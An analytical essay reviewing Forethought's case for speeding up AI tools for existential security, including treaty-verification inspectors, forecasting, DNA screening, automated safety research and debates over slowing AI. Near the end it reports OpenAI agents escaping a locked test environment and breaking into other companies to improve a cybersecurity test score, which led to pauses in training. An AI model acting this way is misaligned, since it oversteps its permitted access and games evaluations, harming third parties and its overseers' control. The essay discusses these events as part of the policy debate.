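1. Both sides agree on an exact question, such as "Has this company trained a model with more than the permitted computing power since January?", and on the possible answers: yes, no, or unable to tell.
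2. Both sides examine the inspector. The side asking the question needs to know that nobody has rigged it, and the side under inspection needs to know that it can't leak.
3. The side under inspection opens its records to the inspector inside a sealed computer system.
4. The inspector studies the records, asks for anything that seems to be missing and releases only the agreed answer.
5. Both sides confirm that the inspector has been reset and has kept nothing.

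A dishonest company could feed the inspector false records. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes tapping the network connections of AI servers and sending the recorded traffic to a separate auditing environment, which discloses only limited information. The design guards against tampering by repeating calculations, cross-checking the results and physically monitoring the equipment. It is meant to work without any chip that both sides have to trust. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could replace the repeated calculations if they become practical for this purpose.

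Inspectors can't tap a data centre they don't know exists, so an agreement between states would also need ways to find hidden computers. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describes approaches he considers workable and argues that investing in them now would affect which agreements are politically possible later. In *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), he makes the case for a wider audience and argues that the new tools need not expose the secrets of states or firms.

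The inspector has two further limits even if nobody cheats. First, several short answers can together reveal a lot. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, which may be enough to reveal the size of a secret project. The parties would therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as the length of the answers.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose the inspector detects 95% of breaches and wrongly accuses 5% of honest companies, and that ten in every thousand inspections involve a breach. It would catch nine or ten real breaches and make about fifty false accusations, so only about one accusation in six would be correct. Such an inspector would be useful for deciding where to look more closely, but automatic penalties based only on its accusations would mostly punish honest companies. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest letting AI enforce some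 treaty provisions only once the systems are robust enough.

### Carrying out the response

Vaintrob called the risk-targeted group a "cop-out cluster". It includes almost any task where AI could speed up work on an important danger, and she wanted specialists in each field to identify those tasks.

Automated safety research covers several kinds of work. Theoretical alignment looks for alignment methods that would work in principle. Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. AI control looks for ways to use a system safely even if it is working against the people who run it. An automated researcher would suggest ideas in these fields, run experiments and learn from the results. For example, ordinary training changes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) in whichever way improves its score. An automated researcher could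 first predict how several possible changes would affect the model's goals, and the developers could then choose the safest.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope that automation could turn alignment from a problem nobody can solve in time into one that mainly requires enough computing power. For this to work, safety research must be automated early enough relative to the research that makes AI more powerful.

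Information security tools would search software for weaknesses before attackers find them and watch for unusual access to a company's computers. They should prevent outsiders from stealing a powerful model and prevent a misaligned model from copying itself elsewhere. They could also make agreements easier, because fewer groups would have a dangerous model and need to agree on what to do with it.

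Pathogen monitoring can help both before and after a virus starts to spread. Screening systems compare orders for synthetic DNA with the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses and stop suspicious orders before they ship. Once a virus is spreading, biosurveillance checks medical or environmental samples for signs of it so that health authorities can contain it early. AI could also tailor advice to each person. An app might advise someone to skip one crowded concert but otherwise carry on as normal. People may follow such advice more willingly than a general instruction to stay at home. Vaintrob used the app to illustrate what cheap AI labour might make possible, and said she wasn't especially excited about it as a way to handle pandemics.

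### A suspected breach

An invented case shows how the three kinds of tool might work together. Two AI developers, Alder and Birch, have agreed not to train any model above a certain size until an outside group has finished its safety tests. A news site then reports that Birch has secretly started training a model above that size. Alder's managers are tempted to start training one too before they fall behind.

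They begin with epistemic tools. Provenance tracing shows that eleven articles about the breach all lead back to one anonymous post. Birch's chief executive denies the story, and a reliability tracker shows that his factual statements have usually been accurate, although he often misses deadlines. An open-source intelligence tool finds that one of Birch's data centres has been using far more electricity than usual. The cause could be a banned training run, more customers or a test of new equipment.

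Before the report, Alder's forecasting system put the chance of a breach at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. It estimates that the new evidence is six times as likely if Birch has broken the agreement as if it hasn't. That changes the odds to 6 to 19, a probability of 24%, which is too high to ignore but still well below even. In the scenario planner's simulations, if Alder starts a large run in reply, Birch nearly always does the same, even when Birch was innocent.

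So Alder asks for an inspection, but Birch refuses to let its rival's staff near its computers. The two companies' negotiating delegates settle on an AI inspector that will examine both companies and report only whether each has stayed under the limit. Alder had not planned to open its own records, but doing so makes the inspection acceptable to Birch.

The inspector clears Alder and reports that Birch has exceeded the limit. This finding raises the probability of a breach from 24% to about 86% if the inspector has the error rates given earlier, catching 95% of breaches and falsely accusing 5% of honest companies. If it had cleared Birch, the probability would have fallen below 2%. The same accusation would probably have been false in a routine check, but it is much more credible here because the epistemic tools had already given Alder good reason to be suspicious.

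Birch then tells an arbitration system that two permitted runs were combined by mistake. Human reviewers confirm this, and Birch agrees to lock the model away until the outside group has tested it.

But the model still exists, so the companies turn to risk-targeted tools. Security software guards the weights against thieves and against the model itself. Automated safety researchers help the outside group check the model for hidden goals and dangerous abilities in days instead of months. Pathogen monitoring plays a small part, in case someone has already used the model to help design a virus.

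The case goes well mainly because Birch cooperates. If Birch had refused all inspection, Alder could have treated the refusal as further evidence, but none of the tools could have forced Birch to open its records. The case also assumes that the tools make independent mistakes. If the forecaster, the inspector and the safety researchers all ran on versions of the same AI model, they could all make the same mistake.

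### Overlaps and omissions

Several of the nine tools could go under more than one heading. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt note that a forecasting system with a good enough record could align rivals' expectations, which is a form of coordination. A treaty inspector produces knowledge, so it is partly an epistemic tool. Screening DNA orders without exposing honest customers' research would count as both structured transparency and pathogen monitoring. Forethought's 2025 paper groups verification with negotiation, but its 2026 series moves verification into a separate cluster called assurance and privacy.

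The categories overlap partly because epistemic and coordination tools are defined by what they help people do, while risk-targeted tools are defined by the danger they address. Automated safety research, for example, is meant to help carry out a response, but much of it consists of finding out what is wrong with a model. Much of the work of carrying out a response, such as running a new regulatory agency, is not specific to one danger.

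Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also give an example that fits none of the three kinds. If hunger makes war more likely, and war makes existential catastrophe more likely, AI that improved crop production could reduce existential risk. The benefit is probably small, because it shrinks at each step. If such a tool cut hunger by a tenth, and hunger accounted for a fifth of the risk of war and war for a fifth of existential risk, the tool would remove 0.4% of existential risk. A more important omission may be tools for recovery. AI that helped survivors restore electricity and farming after a disaster would target no particular danger, but it could keep a collapse from becoming permanent.

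Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt guess that the most important applications will fall within their three kinds. The risk-targeted kind can include almost any tool aimed at a serious danger, so it is hard to see what would prove the guess wrong. Whether it is right matters little, though. They say in a footnote that the categories are not definitive, and in the Forethought appendices they judge applications one at a time, asking whether the market would soon provide a tool anyway and whether building it would speed up AI in general. A negotiation tool and an automated safety researcher get different answers to the second question because they do different things, and recategorizing them would not change those answers.

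Dividing the tools into three kinds could mislead someone judging which ones are dangerous. In the 2025 paper, the warning about small groups gaining power appears under coordination tools. But Forethought has since warned that forecasting and scenario planning could also help people scheme against everyone else, especially if those who can pay for the most computing power get the best advice.

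## The case for speeding these tools up on purpose

Most of these tools will probably exist one day whatever anyone at Forethought recommends, so the 2025 case for working on them depends on timing. The argument in Forethought's paper comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Some AI tools would reduce existential risk.
2. People can change when those tools arrive.
3. While AI is improving fast, even a small change in timing can matter a lot.
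4. Anyone willing to do the work can start without first winning general agreement.
5. Few people are doing it.
6. Therefore, many more of the people who work on existential risk should do it.

A tool meets the first premise only if its benefits outweigh the harm it could do in the wrong hands, and whether they do will vary from tool to tool. Forethought finds it hard to imagine anyone speeding up an important application by decades. But it thinks a speedup of many months or even years is possible for applications that earn little money, that few people have thought of, or that face some other obstacle.

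One reason to think these tools could be built sooner is that products lag behind the technology that makes them possible. Vaintrob thinks AI models often have an ability for months before anyone turns it into something usable. Qureshi (2025) takes up much of the argument in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, written for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, and compares AI tools to the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19. Those vaccines arrived in late 2020, although researchers had proven the underlying technology in the mid-2000s. The comparison shows that long delays happen, but not that a few motivated outsiders could have shortened this one.

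The fourth premise is true of building a tool but less true of using it. Two programmers can write a tool for checking treaty compliance over a summer, but it is no use until two rival governments agree to its use. Acting alone also risks what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. When any one group can release something, the most optimistic group decides for everyone. Suppose ten groups independently consider a tool that would do more harm than good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is about 65%. Vaintrob acknowledges the problem and says people should take extra care not to speed up anything really dangerous.

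As for neglect, Qureshi counted only a handful of projects building epistemic and coordination tools in 2025, while billions of dollars were going into more capable AI agents. The gap could be an opportunity, or builders may have looked and found little worth building.

The conclusion also depends on a claim missing from the five premises, that building these tools is better than the work people in existential risk would give up to do it. Forethought gives two reasons to think it often is. Someone who improves an AI tool can direct far more intellectual labour than someone who does technical research by hand. And people can build different tools in parallel, whereas people in politics often compete for access to the same few decision-makers.

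### A worked example of a close race

Forethought gives several reasons why a few months could matter. When progress is fast, a few months may separate a mediocre tool from a very good one. Other systems may depend on the tool, so delaying it would delay them too. And a small speedup could mean that a protective tool arrives before the danger it guards against instead of after. This last effect is the easiest to work through with numbers.

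Take DNA screening, and AI good enough to help an amateur make a pandemic virus. Nobody knows when either will be ready. Suppose the gap between them follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), with the screening system on average 2 months late and a standard deviation of 6 months. All these numbers are invented. If *m* is the average lag, *s* the speed-up and σ the standard deviation, then

P(tool comes first) = Φ((s − m) / σ)

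where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With no speed-up, the screening system comes first with probability Φ(−2/6), or about 0.37. A 3-month speed-up raises this to Φ(1/6), or about 0.57. The same 3 months do much less when the race is not close:

| Average position of the tool | Chance of coming first | Chance after a 3-month speed-up | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
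| 12 months early | 0.977 | 0.994 | 0.017 |
| 2 months late | 0.369 | 0.566 | 0.197 |
| 12 months late | 0.023 | 0.067 | 0.044 |
| 24 months late | 0.00003 | 0.00023 | 0.0002 |

The argument for speeding up a tool is strongest when the tool would otherwise arrive at about the time it is needed. A tool that would arrive two years too late has to be sped up much more, and one that would arrive a year early hardly needs speeding up.

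Uncertainty about timing can also make a tool worth speeding up. If the tool is 24 months late on average, with a standard deviation of 24 months, a 3-month speed-up raises its chance of coming first from about 0.16 to 0.19. That gain of 3 percentage points is far smaller than in the close race, but about 160 times the gain in the bottom row of the table. Dismissing a tool as hopelessly late therefore requires more confidence about the dates than forecasts of AI progress usually justify.

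Under the third premise, small shifts matter more when AI is improving fast, but this depends on whether the time gained by a push shrinks as progress accelerates. If progress doubles in pace, the average lag falls to 1 month and the standard deviation to 3. A push that still gains 3 months then raises the chance of coming first from 0.37 to 0.75. If the gain also halves, to 6 weeks, the chance rises only to 0.57, the same as with the push at the original pace. The head start from writing code early will probably shrink in this way, because AI will make coding faster for everyone. Winning an institution's trust or changing a law may take as long as ever, so people who finish that work beforehand could keep their whole head start.

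The benefit also depends on how much the tool would help. If having it first would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the extra 0.2 in the close race would lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points. If the team had only a one-in-ten chance of achieving the speed-up, the expected reduction would be 0.02 points, or one chance in 5,000 of preventing the catastrophe. That would be an excellent result for a small team, but slightly more pessimistic guesses at each step could easily make the estimate a hundred times smaller.

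The calculation uses a single arrival time, but a tool that arrives late may still do some good, and an early one does none until people adopt it. In its appendices, Forethought says that it doesn't expect most speed-ups to last, but that one can still be worth the effort if it comes at a crucial time or makes later progress faster.

### Datasets and task evaluation

There are four main ways to bring a tool forward, corresponding roughly to the stages by which a general AI model becomes something people use. Forethought leaves out new learning algorithms, which usually improve AI in general and are hard to target at one application.

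The earliest stage is collecting data and deciding how to score answers. Training an AI forecaster by rewarding accurate predictions of past events is difficult because the model has often already read what happened. Vaintrob suggests using dated records of events that hardly anyone wrote about, such as developments in one small city, so the model has to predict instead of remember. For tools that help people make decisions, Forethought suggests a collection of known mistakes.

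A good scoring method can be more useful than data, because it lets a system practise without a person judging every attempt. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, could improve by playing against itself because the rules of Go determine who wins. Negotiation has no such rules, but an evaluator could invent a dispute, write down each side's secret priorities and calculate the best deal available. If that deal is worth 100 points to the two sides combined and an AI mediator finds one worth 70, the mediator scores 70%. Developers could then train their systems on thousands of invented disputes and compete on a public benchmark.

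Training on such a score may also improve abilities that nobody wanted to speed up. An AI mediator that learns to work out what people are hiding could also help a swindler. Forethought therefore prefers measures that have little effect on a model's other abilities, though it thinks some spillover is acceptable.

Data takes a long time to collect and its benefits come late, but developers can reuse it with each new model. It loses its value if AI can generate equally good data cheaply, or if developers adopt a way of training that no longer needs it. A benchmark also stops being useful once models get nearly everything right or have been trained on the answers. The hardest cases are fields such as philosophy, where there is no independent way to check an answer. For these fields, Vaintrob suggests only finding better signals of quality, perhaps by teaching a model to recognise good taste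 in research.

### Scaffolding and post-training

Scaffolding is software built around a model to break a task into steps, give the model tools and check its work. A scaffold for forecasting might make a model look up how often similar events have happened, generate arguments against its first estimate and average several attempts. Post-training is further training after a model has learned from its main body of text, often to make it better at a particular job.

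This can work quickly. Vaintrob recalled a 2023 paper from Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, which found that such improvements could help a model as much as using 5 to 30 times more compute in its original training. If training compute grew fourfold a year, that would be like getting the next model about one to two and a half years early, at least for the task in question. The counterfactual speed-up (how much earlier the tool arrives because of the effort) would usually be smaller, since other developers would find many of the same tricks.

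Scaffolding also goes out of date fastest. The next model may not need the scaffold, or may not work with it. Forethought mentions earlier machine-translation systems, which deep learning made obsolete. But a forecasting scaffold that lasts only eight months is still worth building if a government needs it in the sixth month. The scaffold could also help train the model that replaces it. Vaintrob and Moorhouse discussed having AI write huge numbers of forecasting questions and grade the answers, and the new model could be trained on the results.

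### Compute allocation

When AI systems do most research, progress in a field will depend heavily on how much computing power it receives. If a company could run 100,000 automated researchers, raising the share working on safety from 2% to 10% would add 8,000 safety researchers as soon as the company reassigned the machines, whereas recruiting and training 8,000 people would take years. Extra computing power can also improve a finished tool, for example by letting a forecaster consider a question for longer.

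People can influence these choices by persuading company leaders or governments that certain tools deserve a large share. The benefit comes once AI can do useful research without much help, but the persuasion has to start well before then. Vaintrob imagines looking back in ten years and most regretting the things that take longest to change, such as how institutions work and where computing power goes.

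New technology is unlikely to make this influence obsolete, but a new chief executive or a rival's product launch could reverse the decision in a day. Of the ways to speed these tools up, this one also fits worst with the claim that anyone can act alone, because only a few people control the largest computing clusters and many others want their attention. Extra computing power also does little good where nobody can tell which of the resulting ideas are right.

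### Interfaces, demand and trust

Some tools will work well and still have no users. A foreign ministry may refuse to put secret cables into a commercial chatbot, however good its advice. A privacy system that keeps the cables inside the ministry might then do more than a better model to get AI advice used. Forethought calls such a system complementary technology. Forethought also suggests simplifying interfaces, working on tools' reputations, and helping important institutions adopt tools quickly.

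Vaintrob returns most often to the problem of adoption. She suggests, among other things, improving the systems people already use instead of asking them to visit a new one, and building for a particular group of decision-makers who want help. Funders could also create demand with an advance market commitment, a promise to pay for something that doesn't yet exist. For example, a foundation could promise a fixed sum to the first fact-checker that attracts a million regular users. But a payment based only on the number of users would reward popularity, so the contract would also have to include a test of accuracy.

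These efforts become useful once the underlying AI is good enough, and without them a capable tool might take years to get its first serious user. Some may not stay useful for long, since AI could soon make a custom interface almost free and a general-purpose assistant might absorb the whole product. Others, such as a ministry's security approval or a trained group of officials, could outlast several generations of models. A trusted brand could also last, which would be harmful if the tool no longer deserved that trust.

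Forethought expects the best way to speed up a tool to depend on what is holding it back and when people need it. The most direct approach isn't always best. For example, if a tool lacks data, a prize for better benchmarks may achieve more than collecting data by hand. Early versions can be useful mainly because they attract investors or show what is possible. In the podcast, Moorhouse suggested that just naming a type of application and talking about it a lot online might get people working on it.

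### Planning for cheap thinking

Forethought makes three recommendations. The first is to move people into building or speeding up the important tools. This includes joining institutions with important functions, such as democratic oversight, and helping them automate their work.

As part of the same recommendation, Forethought advises people to look in their existing work for tasks that come up often, have clear inputs and outputs, and are within reach of AI. A biosecurity group that assesses hundreds of suspicious DNA orders could put each assessment in the same format, record the reasons for each decision and keep its best examples for training. The better records would be of some use even if the work were never automated.

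The second is to plan for a world where intellectual work is abundant. People who work on existential risk are used to choosing strategies that need few staff, because they have few. Vaintrob compares the change to better farming methods, which make it reasonable to grow tomatoes on land once needed for wheat or potatoes. A research group could have AI check every new finding against everything it already believes and point out which plans need rethinking, a task no group of twenty people would spend its time on today.

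Some present work will also stop being worth doing. Vaintrob compares it to digging a hole by hand when an excavator is on its way. If a literature review would take three people a year, and AI could do it in an afternoon eighteen months from now, they should probably wait unless someone needs the results sooner. This advice is riskier than it sounds, because if the AI arrives late, the review may never get done.

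The third recommendation is to get ready to help with automation. People could become experts in a field that would be especially valuable to automate, take jobs at startups or institutions that will need to automate well, or win support for automation from the people whose cooperation it will need. Vaintrob also thinks many people should use AI more in their daily work, though she isn't sure how much this would help them build important tools later.

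### Where the 30% comes from

Forethought proposes that perhaps 30% of people in the existential-risk field should make these tools a focus immediately, and that more than half could reasonably work on related projects once the tools become very important. The paper gives general reasons for both numbers but no calculation. In the podcast, Vaintrob called 30% "just a loose number" and described it as a share for the near future, which is less urgent than the paper's "today". She guessed that it was at least five times the share doing such work at the time, which would put that share at 6% or less.

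The premises support having more people than that, but they don't show whether the share should be 15% or 30%. Choosing between them would require knowing how quickly the benefit of each extra person falls as the best projects fill up. The argument from neglect also weakens as people join, because a field with five times as many people would have fewer obvious gaps. The case for going from 30% to over half therefore has to rest on AI doing a larger share of the important work.

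It is also hard to turn the percentage into a number of people. 80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and 30% of that would be 300. The whole existential-risk field is larger, since it includes people who work on pandemics and other dangers, and estimates of its size are also rough. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that 400 people worked full-time on technical and non-technical AI safety in 2022, and a commenter thought its newer estimate was still much too low because it missed dozens of organisations.

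Reaching 30% would take less upheaval than it seems. An alignment researcher who starts automating her own experiments would count towards it without changing jobs. Many of the others could be newcomers, because the field is growing.

### How readers took it up

Qureshi drew extensively on the Forethought paper but recommended that only a few hundred people, particularly thoughtful and entrepreneurial ones, work on these tools at first. They could prepare the way for others if the field proved promising. She noted that Forethought was more optimistic about many more people joining. 80,000 Hours rates the path "sometimes recommended" because there are few established jobs and much uncertainty about which projects would help. Qureshi advised choosing tools that the market neglects, are unlikely to advance dangerous abilities and are more useful for good purposes than for bad ones.

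A few hundred people is close to 30% of 1,000, so the two recommendations may be closer in numbers than their tone suggests. But Qureshi counted only people working on epistemic and coordination tools, while Forethought's share also includes automated safety research and other work targeting risks. One reader who agreed that the area deserved more attention thought the right share was closer to 5%, partly because businesses would want many of the forecasting and negotiation tools for their own use.

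The idea also entered wider discussions about what effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their time and money) should work on. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* includes AI for better reasoning, decision-making and coordination in an illustrative, unranked list of subjects the movement could take up. This is weak evidence of independent support, since the paper was written by MacAskill, who is part of Forethought.

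Alejandro Acelas took the figure literally. In *Expanding EA's AI Builder Community* (2025), he says he reread the paper, gave up several contracts and set out full-time to get 30% of the field working on such tools, or to find out why that wasn't worth doing. About two months in, he reported that it was hard to move people into this work. He wanted more builders who could make a prototype quickly, show it to users and keep improving it until they loved it. He also kept a few of his earlier projects, including one to automate background checks on people who order DNA.

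The Forethought paper explains how to speed up an application by collecting datasets, but Acelas asked "datasets for what?" He saw few applications, if any, that he could support wholeheartedly. This is a serious problem for the staffing recommendation, because people can't usefully move into a field until it's clear what to build. His post received 26 points on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the copies that survive elsewhere show no comments.

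Forethought's design sketches, published the following February, partly answer him by describing particular tools in enough detail for someone to start building them. Some building was also under way by then. Forethought reported, in a newsletter reply to a reader, that several projects from a 2025 fellowship were continuing, some with money or other support from the Future of Life Foundation, which had run the programme. It was still uncertain whether there would be another fellowship.

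## The rival priorities: waiting, aligning AI directly, or slowing it down

Moving 30% of the existential-risk field onto these tools would take many people away from work that plenty of them think matters more. Some want to align advanced AI and leave the remaining problems to it. Others would rather slow AI down than race to build defences against it.

### Leaving the other problems to superintelligence

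Suppose a company builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work. If the system is misaligned, it takes over, and nobody gets to use AI tools for checking facts or verifying treaties. If it is aligned, it can quickly design better tools than people could in ten years. So building the tools now doesn't help in either case, and alignment is the only problem worth working on today.

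MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this argument to answer it, but they accept it for some problems. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, searching for new drugs by hand helps only until then, because AI's results will far exceed the earlier ones. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, or for technology that reshapes people's preferences, because they expect both to come late. The argument probably also applies to much of the code in today's epistemic tools.

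They then list conditions under which waiting is a mistake. Epistemic disruption meets some of these much better than others.

The case for building these tools early applies best to challenges that arrive early. AI may be able to damage collective reasoning before anyone can use AI to govern the systems doing the damage. That order seems likely, because writing a persuasive message is much easier than designing rules for persuasion that a whole society will accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point about power grabs. A small group could use moderately capable AI to take over a country, and would then control the superintelligence that might otherwise have restored the balance of power.

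Early damage to reasoning is not always permanent, since an aligned superintelligence might repair it. Waiting is a mistake only if the damage is hard to undo or spoils an important decision before it is repaired. The second is easy to imagine, because people will be deciding how to build and govern superintelligence during that period.

Some opportunities also close before superintelligence arrives. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant space agreement has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't include epistemic disruption in their list of challenges where the chance to act is closing, and no obvious treaty would settle the rules for AI fact-checkers. But companies are already deciding how honest their models should be and how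 much they should flatter users, and later models may inherit those standards.

Time lags apply more clearly. Institutions are slow, and people need time to learn enough to make good decisions and to come to trust a forecasting system. If the system predicts events a year ahead, nobody can score those predictions for a year, however intelligent the system is.

The veil of ignorance creates a different kind of window for agreement. While nobody knows who will control superintelligence, rivals may agree to share its benefits, because most of them would value a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources more than a 20% chance of everything. The two have the same expected size, but if, for illustration, value rose with the square root of a party's share, the guarantee would be worth 0.45 and the gamble 0.20. Once someone has won, the winner has no reason to share. The veil of ignorance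 applies poorly to epistemic disruption. People might find neutral rules for fact-checking easier to accept before they know whose claims will fail, but most politicians already have some idea whose will.

The remaining reasons for early work are that it can change when superintelligent help arrives, what it is like and who gets it. Officials may lack permission to use the best models, or may choose AI advisers for loyalty and shared ideology, as many now choose human ones. A sycophantic superintelligence would be a poor guide even if it obeyed its users perfectly. These concerns all apply to epistemic disruption, since the tools are supposed to provide good advice. The argument is partly a concession to people who want to wait, though. Anyone who plans to hand problems to superintelligence should want decision-makers who can use it well.

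In a November 2026 article for Forethought, Stefan Torges doubts that people could hand over all their moral questions to AI. AI might tell someone what they would value after centuries of reflection, but hearing the answer wouldn't make them value it. They would also have to decide which way of simulating their reflection to trust, and the simulations might disagree. This is a good objection to the idea that aligned AI would finish humanity's moral thinking, but a weaker reason to build philosophy tools now, because the same difficulty would exist later.

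Three of the reasons therefore apply strongly to epistemic disruption: it comes early, trust takes time to build, and the quality of later help can be influenced. They are reasons to prioritise work on adoption, track records and model honesty over writing software that will soon be out of date.

### Working directly on alignment

An alignment researcher could agree with all this and still put alignment first, because society can correct many mistakes about fact-checking but may have no chance to correct a misaligned superintelligence. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt include automated safety research among their risk-targeted tools, so the disagreement is mostly about the epistemic and coordination tools, and about how far AI will have changed the world before the most dangerous systems arrive.

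In *The first type of transformative AI?*, Forethought argues that focusing on AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) is a bet on one of the article's three paths, the silent intelligence explosion. Each path leaves the world in a different state when AGI arrives, so each favours different work beforehand.

| Path | The world when AGI arrives | Work it favours |
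|---|---|---|
| Silent explosion | Institutions are much as they are today | Automating safety research, preparing for a coordinated slowdown, and deferring most other problems |
| Turbocharged economy | AI is a major political issue, different groups may hold power, and governments may lag behind industry | Legal and technical rules for AI agents, and a healthy balance of power |
| Epistemics first | People with the right AI systems understand their situation far better than anyone can now | Plans that need ambitious coordination, and ways to measure which tools deserve trust |

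The article considers two defences of the bet. One is that AGI will come so rapidly that no other use of AI has time to spread. The other is that if the explosion takes the world by surprise, few people will have worked on safety, so each of them could make an unusually large difference.

The leverage defence can succeed even if a silent explosion is unlikely. Suppose the chance of one is 20%, and a year of alignment work would do five times as much good on that path as a year of other work would do on the other paths. If each kind of work is worthless outside its own path, the alignment work has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 = 1, and the other work has 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If the multiplier is three instead of five, the value of the alignment work falls to 0.6 and the other work is better. The disagreement is therefore as much about the multiplier as about the probability of a silent explosion.

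Forethought answers the objection that AGI may arrive rapidly by arguing that current systems already seem nearly able to power other large changes, that technology rarely advances in large jumps, and that people can adopt a product quickly once it is good enough. The point about jumps is the least convincing. Past technologies didn't do the research that improved them, so their history is a poor guide to what happens once AI does.

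In response to the argument about leverage, the paper says that early changes offer leverage too. Only people alive before the first big change can shape it, whereas more people, and eventually a great deal of AI labour, will be available to work on later ones. Early changes are also easier to predict. The writers doubt that they and their readers are in practice well placed to help in a silent explosion. That seems right for most outsiders, but less so for safety researchers inside the leading companies.

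"AI Tools for Existential Security" says that focusing on the silent path isn't clearly wrong, but suggests that the path probably gets too much attention because it is easier to picture than a world that AI has already transformed several times. If the path is dangerous but avoidable, people could also try to leave it by developing other uses of AI sooner, as in the ordering argument.

### Which path 2026 resembles

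The AI transition has been visible in 2026. ChatGPT has more than 760 million weekly users, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI regularly makes breakthroughs in mathematics and outperforms people at many parts of software development and cybersecurity. Autonomous agents have also caused trouble outside the companies that made them. Forethought reports that by October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents.

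This looks most like the start of the turbocharged economy, in which people learn to handle autonomous agents by trial and error. There are also signs of epistemics first, since many people now get information from AI, but widespread use doesn't necessarily lead to better collective decisions.

The explosion could still come before either path has made much progress. Employees of the leading companies wrote in July that their employers believed they could be close to automating AI research. Davidson's argument that shorter timelines make an explosion more likely also supports this possibility. If it happened, the world would face superintelligence with plenty of warning but almost the same institutions it has today. For someone choosing what to work on, that would be similar to the silent path.

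Rapid AGI looks more plausible than it did in 2025, which strengthens one defence of direct alignment work. The other defence, that an intelligence explosion would happen while nobody was paying attention, is harder to make now that company executives talk publicly about slowing down to prepare for one.

The time left to prepare also depends on when AI becomes dangerous. Cotton-Barratt, writing for Forethought in November, guessed that most of the risk of losing control comes late, once AI is superhuman even at tasks whose results are hard to check. He was uncertain enough to recommend investing in several kinds of alignment work at once. If he is right, better reasoning and coordination could help people prepare before then. Making present systems safe should take priority over improving reasoning and coordination if the danger comes earlier.

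### The case for slowing down

Anyone who builds a protective tool has to guess which danger it will be needed for, whereas a slower intelligence explosion would give people more time to deal with all the dangers, including any that nobody has foreseen. In the DNA-screening race, delaying dangerous AI by three months would improve the odds just as much as finishing the screening system three months sooner. The delay would also help every other defence and, unlike any software, would give courts, parliaments and treaty negotiators more time.

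The most far-reaching version of this view is a ban on superintelligence. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures on a Future of Life Institute letter calling for one. Most people who want a full pause want every country to join it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the campaign group Pause AI as asking mainly for an international treaty that China would also sign.

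In the 2025 appendices, Forethought prefers speeding up good uses partly because it is more cooperative. Many people are working in earnest to advance powerful technologies, and delay harms them and everyone who would benefit. Trying to slow them down therefore creates opponents, whereas almost anyone can support a better pandemic warning system.

Building these tools is also easier than slowing AI down, because one successful developer is enough to produce a breakthrough. If some investors or companies hold back, others can take their place and collect the reward. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how rivals can catch up when researchers gossip or change jobs, or when outsiders reconstruct a leading lab's methods from public information. Sometimes just learning that something can be done is enough to make rivals pour effort into doing it too.

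*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* was more favourable to slowing down and included it among the ways to prepare. A country with a strong lead could take stabilising measures during the fastest period of progress, and might keep its lead by promising to share the benefits with countries behind it. Sensible regulations, such as safety tests before release, could also reduce the peak speed as a side effect, though MacAskill and Moorhouse thought the regulations would probably need international agreement to work.

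Their other route is to start the explosion earlier. If researchers found many of the easy improvements to algorithms now, fewer would remain when AI took over the research, and the feedback loop would run into limits on computing power sooner. The same reasoning counts against some kinds of pause. If companies stopped research but kept buying chips, progress might be faster when they resumed. But starting early gives up guaranteed preparation time for only a chance of a gentler explosion, so it is a gamble even if the theory is sound.

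### What happened when companies paused

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score better on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that AI development might have to slow down to give society time to prepare for new abilities.

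A week later, employees of several leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that both companies had endorsed it.

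The letter said the world "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the necessary tools, but it didn't ask anyone to pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summed up the reasoning: no company or country can slow things down alone.

Anthropic reported in August that it had also paused use of its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused training again in September after another escape and cancelled a planned release. Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" the same month.

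These events weaken the claim that slowing down is adversarial. In 2025 it was reasonable to expect AI developers to resist a slowdown, but by the following summer many of them wanted at least the ability to slow down. However, it is easier to get support for having that ability than for using it, and a company may reconsider if a pause would mean losing customers.

The claim that delay needs broad agreement holds up better. A company can plainly stop its own work without asking anyone. Whether that slows the field depends on how far ahead it is. If the leading company pauses for *T* months, its nearest rival is *L* months behind, and the rival carries on at the same speed, then

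delay to the frontier = the smaller of T and L

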